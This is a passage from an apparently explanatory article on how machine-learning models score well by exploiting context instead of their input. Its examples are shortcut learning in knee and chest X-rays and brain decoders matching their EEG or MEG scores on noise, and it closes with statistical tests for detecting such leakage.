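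The audit also found that 2.1% of the questions had a wrong answer key or a scoring error, and that 6.0% were ambiguous or impossible to answer. Such faults matter more after B-Clean has been applied to a test. If MicroVQA had the same share of faulty questions, it would have about 84 of them. A model can match a wrong answer key only by luck, so many of these would remain after the cleaning. If half did, they would make up about a sixth of the 240 questions left.

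### Beer, beans and knees

The second failure is harder to detect because the model does need the input. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists a well-known case from chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and some networks learned to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network would do well on stored X-rays, many of which show patients already treated. It would be least reliable when nobody has noticed the collapsed lung yet, which is when patients need it most.

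Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a simple image network on knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray cannot plausibly show. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the more than 25,000 X-rays came from a large American study of arthritis. The network's AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

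These results were not flukes. The researchers linked the predictions to other information in the X-rays, not to traces of beer in the knee. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic. The network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

A small calculation shows how far such context can go. Suppose that two clinics supply equal numbers of X-rays, and that 60% of the patients at the first avoid beer but only 30% at the second. Two thirds of all the people who avoid beer are then at the first clinic, compared with 36% of those who drink it. If a network can recognise the clinic and nothing else, its AUC is

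$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2},$$

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that have the cue. Here that is 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.36)/2, or 0.65, which is higher than the result for beans. The network has learned something true about the two clinics and nothing about how beer affects knees.

Removing the cue, for example by covering the clinic's marker, may not solve the problem. Hill and colleagues found that they could not simply remove or adjust the features that the network relied on. According to Dartmouth Health, their attempts had little effect because the network switched to a pattern it had previously ignored. This is expected when several features carry the same information. If the clinics also use different machines and brightness settings, covering the marker removes only one of three signs of the clinic. The network may have made little use of the other two during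 training because the marker was visible.

Some cues can't be removed without destroying the evidence. A knee X-ray probably contains information about a patient's age and sex, and both are related to how much beer people drink. A network that predicted beer drinking from these cues would be using features of the knee itself, and its predictions might even work at other clinics, but it would not have found an effect of beer on the knee.

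If the researchers had trained the network to predict a disease instead, readers might have mistaken an AUC of 0.73 for a medical finding. The network would have used the same shortcuts, but people would have had less reason to look for them.

### Race from chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, it was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the group and the hospitals. The networks also did well on X-rays of the hand and neck.

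To look for an explanation, the researchers then tried to predict race from patient information other than images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The researchers also trained networks on altered images. Clipping the brightest parts, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Networks even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

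However, when they trained a network on data in which the groups had equal rates of disease, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease could therefore matter more than the test with diagnoses alone suggested, but balancing a dataset usually means discarding some of it, so the network may also have done worse because it had fewer examples.

These experiments make it very unlikely that the result was a fluke or came from a single marker in a corner, but they can't rule out context the researchers did not measure. Gichoya and colleagues argued that in two of their datasets, staff X-rayed all patients in the same places and in the same way, "presumably independently of race". They also found that networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still worked.

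Even within one hospital, however, staff don't X-ray all patients in the same way. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Those too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and the beam enters through the front. The two views differ in the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades. If patients of one race are X-rayed in bed more often, the view will help a network predict race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that the view and other technical settings contribute substantially to such predictions. It cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which also found that correcting for these settings made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in some groups.

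The view alone can't explain an AUC of 0.97. By the formula for the two clinics, a single yes-or-no cue would have to be 94 percentage points more common in one group than in the other to produce that score. Many weaker cues could produce it together, and some of them might come from the body.

Brightness may be one cue that models use instead of the evidence they are meant to read. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether a network can predict race from the number of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts contain nothing about the shape of the ribs or lungs, because shuffling the pixels would not change them. Sutariya and Petersen note that the counts were enough to identify race. It is still unclear where the information comes from, because the shades depend on the machine's exposure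 and processing as well as on how much tissue the beam passes through.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a program that finds differences between two sets of X-rays and puts them into words. Based on a comparison of X-rays from White and Asian patients, the paper concludes that networks can predict race largely because of non-biological differences, such as how staff took the images. That may be right, but a list of differences can't show how much each one contributes to a network's accuracy.

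The tests at other hospitals rule out quirks of one hospital, such as a particular scanner's border, but not patterns that hospitals share. If hospitals across the country are more likely to X-ray members of one group at the bedside, a network that relies on the X-ray view to predict race will work in all of them. The evidence for sex in retinal photographs is stronger in this respect, because researchers measured some of the differences without the network and taught doctors to see them. Nobody has done the same for race in chest X-rays.

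The evidence therefore supports the claim that networks can predict self-reported race from X-rays taken in these American hospitals, but it doesn't show that race is visible in the body. Race in this study is a social category that patients chose for themselves, and it can be associated with where they are treated and how ill they are when they arrive. A network that picks up these differences is using real information about how hospitals treat different groups.

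Diagnostic models may not use this information. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze it, and then tried to predict race from the features it had learned. The AUC was 0.64, far below what networks trained to recognise race achieve. On X-rays from a second hospital it was 0.62, and cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Even an AUC of 0.64 shows only that the features contain some information about race, not that the network used it for any diagnosis.

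### Health insurance from chest X-rays

The signal for health insurance is much weaker. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reported an AUC of 0.70 for predicting whether patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Another group, led by Jason Adleberg, reached 0.709 for insurance status, according to AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye*.

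Age is an obvious explanation. Almost all Americans get Medicare, another public insurance, at 65, and X-rays show age quite well. In the 2020 paper, maps of the areas that influenced the network highlighted joints and the edges of bones when it predicted either insurance or age. The researchers suspected that the network was using age to predict insurance. The maps are only a hint, because a network can focus on the right region but use the wrong feature in it, as *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye.

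In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this explanation by using only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease or medical devices. This left 41,571 images from one collection and 10,220 from another. Their best networks distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.67 in the first collection and 0.68 in the second. In the version published in July 2026, the first figure is about 0.70.

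They also predicted insurance from age, race and sex without the images. The best AUC was 0.59, so they concluded that these characteristics do not explain the result. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because they sorted ages into three broad groups, one of which runs from 1 to 39. An X-ray of a 20-year-old probably looks different from one of a 38-year-old, so the image network may have had more precise information about age than the other model. The evidence on race is better, because a network trained and tested only on White patients also reached 0.67.

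The most telling result came when Chen and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares and kept only the top left one. The AUC was 0.65, almost the same as for the whole image, though that square shows mostly the shoulder and the background. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the network may have picked up differences in equipment, clinical settings or how patients were treated. They used both frontal views, and their main analysis does not control for the view or the machine.

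Context could explain this result far more easily than the result for race. A single yes-or-no cue would produce an AUC of 0.67 if it were 34 percentage points more common among patients with one type of insurance, and several smaller differences could together have the same effect.

Even if the network were detecting something about the patients themselves, it might not be poverty, for which the researchers use insurance as a proxy. They counted Medicare as public insurance, and people under 65 usually qualify for it because of a disability or kidney failure. The signal also reveals little about any one person. If the network's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the blood-test example, an AUC of 0.67 would mean identifying the right type of insurance for about 62% of patients when both types are equally common.

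A difference between insurance groups can also shrink when researchers compare patients of similar age. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined how often 117 chest X-ray models wrongly reported a finding in patients with different types of insurance. Within hospitals, the groups differed significantly in 116 of the models. But 81% of the X-rays of Medicare patients came from people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Among patients in the same age band, the difference was significant in only 18 models. The number fell partly because smaller groups vary more by chance. The median difference fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 percentage points, while the difference expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4.

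## Can text and pictures be read from brain recordings?

Brain recordings are much poorer inputs than chest X-rays, which give a network a sharp picture of the body. Many of the programs that decode brain recordings include a language model or an image generator that can produce a convincing answer without using the recording. Some of these programs did equally well when researchers replaced the brain signal with random numbers. Others decode the signal well enough that a paralysed man uses one to keep a full-time job.

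### What the instruments measure

Neurons send electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain to record the pulses of individual neurons. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with four grids of 64 electrodes each in the area that controls the movements of speech. Each electrode picks up pulses from nearby neurons and the combined activity of the tissue around them, but the grids record almost nothing from the rest of the brain.

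*Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It tracks changes millisecond by millisecond, but it detects neurons only when many are active together, and the skull spreads their signals so widely that neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same thing. *Magnetoencephalography* (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The skull hardly distorts these fields, but they are extremely weak, and most scanners are too bulky to wear. With either method, different patterns of brain activity can produce the same readings, so finding the source of a signal is an ill-posed inverse problem.

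*Functional MRI* (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds after neurons become active. It divides the brain into voxels a few millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It locates activity better than EEG or MEG does, but blends the responses to all the words a person hears within a few seconds.

Some detail finer than a voxel can survive in fMRI recordings. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) reviews a 2005 experiment in which a program combined many voxels to tell which line orientation a person was looking at. This worked even though, in animals, cells that respond to the same orientation form columns narrower than a voxel. The experimenters proposed that each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells for some orientations than for others, and that these weak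 biases add up across voxels. Researchers still disagree about whether the information comes from these biases.

### Sentences from EEG

A language model writes one word at a time, predicting each one from the words before it. During training, developers usually supply the correct previous words, even where the model guessed wrong. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it speeds up learning. Some researchers also used it when testing their EEG decoders, which made the scores almost meaningless.

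Suppose a volunteer in an EEG cap reads "She put the kettle on", and a decoder ignores the EEG completely. With teacher forcing, it might make these guesses:

| Correct words supplied | Decoder's guess | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | He | She |
| She | was | put |
| She put | the | the |
| She put the | book | kettle |
| She put the kettle | on | on |

With teacher forcing, which gives it the correct preceding words, the decoder gets two words out of five right, because anyone who knows English can guess "on" after "She put the kettle". Without teacher forcing, it has to continue from its own guesses, and it might write "He was born in London", which shares no words with the right answer. A device for patients would have to work from its own guesses too, since nobody could supply the correct words.

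Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, retested a well-known decoder that feeds EEG signals into BART, a pretrained language model. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained one version of the decoder on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each version on both. Their main score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence:

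| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The EEG made no useful difference in any row, while teacher forcing nearly tripled the score. For one lukewarm film review, the decoder with teacher forcing produced the same garbled sentence from EEG as from noise. Without teacher forcing, it turned the EEG into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". From noise, it wrote about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. It probably picked up this style from Wikipedia biographies. The test sentences were not in the training data, so it cannot have memorised them.

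Jo and colleagues tried two other language models and found one possible exception, T5. Without teacher forcing, it scored 16.64 when they trained and tested it on EEG and 15.54 when they used noise for both. On a second combination of datasets, the gap was only half a point. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025) compared models more broadly and found that many did at least as well on noise as on EEG.

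Such comparisons show that these models were not reading text from the EEG, but a better model or better recordings might still reveal information about language in it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, attribute the failure to the recordings. A person's EEG changes with attention, tiredness and shifts in the electrodes. In the older datasets, no one read the same sentence in more than one session, so a model had little chance to learn what stays the same between sessions.

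Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded two volunteers with a 128-channel cap for eight days. The researchers had chosen them from seven candidates for their ability to concentrate, after five days of meditation training. The volunteers read Chinese sentences and then repeated them in their heads. In the second half of the experiment, each of 252 sentences appeared 16 times.

They also replaced writing text with an easier task. Without teacher forcing, their networks predict an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a sentence. The score is the correlation between the predicted and correct embeddings. Compared with 0.065 on noise, the best network reached 0.17, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the numbers. When the researchers scored written text instead, again without teacher forcing, the results on EEG were no better than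 on noise. The best network's word error rate was about 109% on both, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

Even this weak result depended on testing with sentences that had also appeared in training, though the test recordings came from different sessions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repetitions with new sentences and kept the total recording time the same, the best network's correlation fell to 0.070, about the level for noise. The network may have learned little more than how to tell the training sentences apart.

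The researchers also compared the recordings directly, using a measure on which higher numbers mean greater similarity. For the same person on different days, the average was 18.3 when the sentence was the same and 17.7 when it was different. For recordings made close together, the averages were 21.7 for the same sentence and 21.5 for different ones. The time of recording therefore mattered far more than the sentence. Between two people, recordings of different sentences were slightly more alike than recordings of the same one, so differences this small may have nothing to do with language.

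Zhang and colleagues estimate that EEG would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence, some 40 times as many as they had, to match the correlation between translations of a sentence into different languages. They extrapolated linearly to get this figure and warn that returns may diminish. They also accept that noise in the EEG limits what any model can decode.

### Time as a giveaway

Because EEG changes over time, a decoder can use when a recording was made as a shortcut to the right answer. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could identify from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But they had shown all 50 photographs of each kind one after another, in a 25-second block, and used some photographs from each block for training and others for testing. If the pandas all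 appeared in the third minute and the pianos in the fourth, a network that detected the slow drift of the signal could identify the object even if the EEG contained no information about it.

Ren Li and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021). They recorded new volunteers and showed the different kinds of object in random order, so that the time of a recording no longer revealed the answer, and the method failed. The original team had also used its EEG results to help a computer classify photographs, but Li and colleagues found that random codes worked at least as well.

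Leakage can also occur when several people read the same sentences. If one person's recording of a sentence is in the training set and another's is in the test set, the decoder may only have to recognise a sentence from its training data. Yin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) that the usual ways of dividing such data have this fault. A similar problem affects medical studies that put different parts of one patient's EEG in the training and test sets, because a network can learn to recognise the patient and recall the diagnosis. In 2024, Geoffrey Brookshire and colleagues found that splitting the data this way greatly exaggerated how well networks could detect Alzheimer's disease in new patients.

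A subtler timing shortcut affected an influential study of MEG and EEG by d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. For each word a person hears or reads, their network receives a three-second piece of the recording, starting when the word starts. It analyses all the pieces from a sentence together, which improved accuracy by an average of 50% over analysing them separately. But the pieces overlap, so the same spike can appear in more than one. If a spike appears 1.00 seconds into one word's piece and 0.85 seconds into the next word's, the second word must have started 0.15 seconds after the first. The first word was therefore short, and is more likely to be "the" than "supermarket".

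Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, measured how much this matters, using MEG from a volunteer who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The network had to identify the 50 most common words, so guessing would give 2%. These were its scores:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, pieces analysed together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
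| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each piece analysed separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8% |

The artificial signal contained nothing from the brain, yet it scored almost as well as the MEG. Without overlaps it still scored above 2%, perhaps because the network could use each word's position in the sentence. In two of the nine datasets in the original study, every word stayed on the screen for the same time, so the overlaps couldn't help identify the words. Analysing the pieces together had helped in every dataset except these two.

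Removing the shortcut lowered the score but made the predictions more useful. Jayalath and Parker Jones built sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water, by joining recordings of single words. They analysed each word separately and combined the results with a language model. On their 100 simplest sentences, the word error rate was 73.8% with the language model alone and 74.3% with MEG alone, even with five recordings of each word. Combining the two reduced it to 36.6%. As in lip-reading, the signal and knowledge of language rule out different words.

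When the researchers shuffled the brain predictions among the words, the error rose to 88.3%, so the improvement came from the recordings. But the task was much easier than conversation. The vocabulary had only 92 words, and the researchers gave the program the number of words in each sentence and the time each word began. They also included a hint that the speaker was supposed to be a patient, and without it the error was 55.2%. With only one recording of each word, the error was 65.6%. The volunteer was also listening to speech, which produces a stronger and better-timed response than silently thinking of words.

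### Pictures from fMRI

Programs that reconstruct what a person sees usually work in two steps. A *translator* converts fMRI signals into a numerical description of the picture, and a *generator* draws a picture from that description. If the description leaves out the colour of a giraffe's surroundings or the position of its legs, a modern generator fills in realistic but invented details, much as MRI software fills in anatomy that the scanner did not measure.

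Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) retested two of these programs in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. Both had produced striking pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The researchers found that the photographs fall into only about 40 groups, each describable in one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs came from the same groups, and many test photographs had close matches in the training set, even in layout. A translator that identifies the right group can therefore get an impressive picture from the generator. If all 40 groups were equally common, identifying the group would take only 5.3 bits of information per picture.

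They then tried the programs on a second dataset, whose makers had deliberately used different kinds of object for training and testing. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. When the volunteers had looked at simple geometric shapes, the programs produced realistic scenes. An older program without a text-guided generator produced images that were less polished but closer to the originals on both datasets.

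The failure on new kinds of picture has a mathematical cause. The translators use linear regression, and Shirakawa and colleagues show that the description they predict is always a weighted sum of the descriptions in the training set:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} m_i\, y_i.$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the description of training picture *i*, and the brain recording determines only the weights *m*ᵢ. Suppose a description consists of three numbers, for fur, wheels and snow, and the training set contains only cats (1, 0, 0) and cars (0, 1, 0). Any weighted sum of these has zero for snow, so the translator can't describe a ski slope, however clearly the fMRI recording shows one. In simulations, training on more varied groups solved this problem.

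Real translators use far more numbers, but they failed in a similar way. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data, for example all the skiing pictures, and tested the translator on that group. It often identified the correct group 0% of the time, while random guessing among the 40 groups would be right 2.5% of the time. Even when the training data included every group, at least one of the 8,859 training pictures almost always matched the translator's description of a test picture at least as well as the test picture itself did.

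A popular score hides these failures. It measures how often the predicted description is closer to the correct picture than to one other test picture, so guessing gives 50%. The translators often scored above 50% even on groups missing from their training. For example, a description of a surfer is wrong for a picture of a skier, but it still counts as a success if the other picture shows a pizza.

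Selective examples can also mislead. One of the two original studies generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the readings of every voxel, which destroyed the link between the recordings and the photographs, and still obtained convincing pictures by choosing the best of five. A program that picked one of 40 equally common groups at random on each attempt would pick the right one at least once in five attempts for 12% of photographs, which would provide enough good examples for a figure in a paper.

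Finally, they gave the generators perfect descriptions, calculated from the photographs themselves. The results generally showed the right kind of object but did not look much like the originals. So the two generators could not have reproduced what a person saw even if the translator had made no mistakes.

Simpler methods have reconstructed pictures unlike any in their training data. Kamitani and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which volunteers looked at grids of 10 by 10 patches. The decoder predicted the contrast of small areas of the grid separately and then combined the predictions. After training on 440 random patterns out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, it could reconstruct letters and geometric shapes. The reconstructions were crude, but the method used no generator that could have supplied the letters.

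Reconstructing pictures that people only imagine is harder. In 2024, Koide-Majima and colleagues reported a major advance using a method based on generative AI. An independent reanalysis in November 2025 found that the team had shown only its best examples and had used partly circular measures of success. In a fair comparison, the method's main innovations had no visible advantage over existing techniques. One of them, a sampling step meant to apply Bayes' rule, gave the same results as ordinary optimisation.

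### Typing and speech

Brain2Qwerty, a program from Meta, decodes what people type. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked skilled typists to memorise short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the result. They recorded 20 people with MEG and 20 with EEG, with five people in both groups. Everyone typed the same 128 sentences, so the researchers kept all copies of a sentence, and any sentences that closely resembled it, together in either the training or the test data.

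The average *character error rate*, which is like the word error rate but counts characters, was 32% for MEG and 67% for EEG. The EEG output often got short, common words right and the rest wrong. One of the best examples correctly reproduced "la", "de" and "los", but turned a sentence about types imposing challenges into one about jealousy and acts.

Two results show that the MEG decoder was reading finger movements. First, a part of the network that receives only half a second of MEG, without neighbouring letters or a language model, had an error rate of 52% on correctly typed characters, compared with about 86% for always guessing the most common character. Second, the network tended to confuse keys close together on the keyboard, a pattern a language model would not be expected to produce. Brain2Qwerty also receives the timing of each key press, but Jayalath and Parker Jones tested it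 with artificial signals and found that timing explains little of its performance.

The language model still contributed to the final text. One volunteer meant to type "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" but repeatedly hit neighbouring keys and typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS". The program produced the intended sentence. A user would want this correction, but it means the output was not an exact record of what the volunteer typed.

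A second version no longer needs the timing of the key presses. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each and reached an average word error rate of 39%, with 22% for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports a word accuracy of 8% for other non-invasive methods, an error rate of about 92%.

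Text decoded from implants has far fewer errors. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, decoded the finger movements that two paralysed people attempted. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, one of them typed 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. The other was slower. Even the best participant in the MEG study had almost 14 times as many errors as the faster typist.

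Most of this gap probably comes from signal quality, because the MEG study had other advantages. Its volunteers were healthy and really moved their fingers, which should have made their typing easier to decode. The MEG decoder also used a large language model, while the implant used a much simpler one that considers only five words at a time. The implant needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate. The gap between EEG and MEG is harder to attribute to signal type alone, because the MEG scanner had 306 sensors and the EEG cap had 61 on the scalp.

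The error rate for MEG can fall below 39%, however. In the Meta study, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, with no plateau so far. A better language model could also reduce errors, but only to a limit. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates this limit for an older kind of device, in which letters flash on a screen and EEG detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. It separates the errors a perfect language model would remove from those that remain because the EEG is too noisy.

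Speech implants have improved quickly. In 2021, David Moses and colleagues used a 50-word vocabulary to decode sentences that a paralysed man was trying to say, with a median word error rate of 25.6%. The man in Card and colleagues' study, who has the motor neurone disease ALS, can use a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. When he mouthed them silently, which is faster and less tiring for him, it got 96.5% right.

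At home, where he chooses his own words, the results are less accurate. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53% as entirely correct and 26% as mostly correct, and he corrected another 13% himself. His ratings were strict, and a single wrong plural was enough to keep a sentence from being rated entirely correct. But some errors would be invisible to anyone else. For example, he rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

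## Which tests separate reading an input from guessing by its context?

Every test detects some ways of scoring well without the evidence and misses others. Replacing brain recordings with random numbers showed that several decoders were only guessing likely sentences, but it would not have detected that another network was using the context within knee X-rays.

### What the input adds to the context

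The tests all try to find out how much the input reduces uncertainty about the target for someone who already has the context. If *Y* is the target, *X* the input and *C* the context, this amount is the *conditional mutual information*:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the target given the context alone, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after adding the input. *MIRL* (2026) uses a formula of this form to measure how much each word in a model's description of a picture depends on the picture.

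An input can be informative and still add nothing to what its context already provides. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) splits the information that a text and a picture together provide about an answer into what the text provides and what the picture adds. An X-ray that clearly shows a fracture is informative about the diagnosis, but it adds almost nothing if the question already mentions the fracture.

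Testers can estimate how much information an input adds to its context by measuring how far a model's log loss drops when it gets the input as well as the context. This works because conditional entropy is the lowest log loss any model can reach. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) uses this test for figures in scientific papers, and notes that the result also depends on how well the model is calibrated. Suppose the context leaves 0.7 bits of uncertainty and the input lowers this to 0.6, a gain of 0.1 bits. If a poor context-only model has a loss of 0.9 bits and the full model reaches 0.6, the input seems to add 0.3 bits, three times the true gain. Testers should therefore train a separate model on the context alone, as carefully as they train the full model.

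Accuracy can fail to show that a model has gained information from an input. Suppose that, judging by their symptoms, 80% of a group of patients have a tumour. An X-ray raises the probability to 95% for half of them and lowers it to 65% for the rest. The best answer is still "tumour" for everyone, so accuracy is 80% with or without the X-ray. But the average uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits, and a doctor would want to know which half a patient is in. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Altering the object that a question was about often weakened a model's support for the right answer without changing the answer it gave.

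Accuracy can also be high when the input adds nothing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 452 questions about findings on chest X-rays without showing it the X-rays. It got 91.8% right. The finding was present in every case, and the model nearly always answers "yes".

### Counting the answers that change

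Most tests record only whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once with the input and once with the context alone. It gets 140 questions right only with the input and 60 right only without it. The other 800 are scored the same both times. The input therefore raises accuracy by (140 − 60)/1,000, or 8 percentage points.

If the input made no difference, each of the 200 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the actual imbalance with this expectation:

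$$\frac{(140-60)^2}{140+60} = 32.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 32 or more less than once in ten million. If the test had only 100 questions, with counts of 14 and 6 instead of 140 and 60, the gain would still be 8 points, but the statistic would be 3.2, which could easily be luck.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If all 1,000 concern the same 50 patients, one unusual patient can change 20 answers at once. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore estimated their margins of error by resampling whole patients instead of single questions. Many models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so testers should repeat the run with the input and count how many results change even though the input is the same.

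An 8-point gain shows that something in the input helped the model. A grey border left by the scanner could produce the same gain.

### Removing or swapping the input

The simplest test is to remove the input. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a thorough version for multiple-choice questions, in which the model gets both the picture and the question, only one of them, or neither. A model that beats chance with neither must be getting clues from the answer options. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also uses a blank picture, a picture with shuffled pixels, and a similar but wrong picture.

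If the score barely falls, it is not evidence that the model reads the input. But a large fall may only reflect how a model reacts when something is missing. Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of them about whether a finding was present. They then replaced every X-ray with noise or with a photograph of a cat. Three vision-language models that normally used the X-rays now answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered at all. Their accuracy on those questions was simply the share for which "no" was correct. (One of them usually refused to answer about the cat "because there is no chest".)

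Swapping avoids this problem because the model still gets a real X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, in whom the finding was either the same (present or absent, as before) or the opposite. They then counted how many of the originally correct answers changed:

| System | Finding the same | Finding the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (X-ray only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
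| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every input. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray showed the same finding as when it showed the opposite one, so it was reacting to the change of image, not to the finding. If a test had counted only changed answers, Mistral would have appeared to be reading the X-rays. The other four systems responded to the finding, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

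X-rays with opposite findings differ in other ways too. Patients with fluid around the lungs are more likely to have tubes and to be X-rayed in bed. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped only X-rays taken from the same view, the gap between the two columns shrank from 23–42 points to 16–34 across the four systems. Some of what looks like reading may therefore be a response to how staff took the X-ray.

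### Shuffling the labels

Unlike swapping, which tests a finished model, shuffling labels tests the procedure that produced it. Researchers randomly reassign the labels among the cases, then repeat the training, model selection and testing. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the inputs, so a sound procedure should score at chance on average. A procedure that tries 50 models and reports the best test score will average above chance, which exposes the flaw. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score luck can produce.

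Ordinary shuffling can't reveal a shortcut, because it breaks the label's links to both the hospital and the disease. Shuffling labels only within each hospital solves this problem. In the earlier example, where 60% of patients at one clinic and 30% at the other avoid beer, a network that recognises only the clinic would still reach an AUC of 0.65 after such a shuffle. If the original network does no better, it has probably learned nothing beyond the clinic.

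Shuffling labels can also miss duplicates. If two copies of a scan receive different random labels, memorizing one copy doesn't help a model predict the other's label. To catch duplicates, testers have to give all copies of a case the same shuffled label.

### Splitting by person, place and time

False results most often come from a test set that isn't separate from the training data. A random split can put Monday's scan of a patient in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set. Splitting by person prevents the model from recognising the patient, and splitting by site prevents it from using the quirks of a hospital it has already seen. Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones keeps it from using information from the future. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that such leakage often causes no visible errors, only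 unusually high accuracy and suspiciously smooth learning curves.

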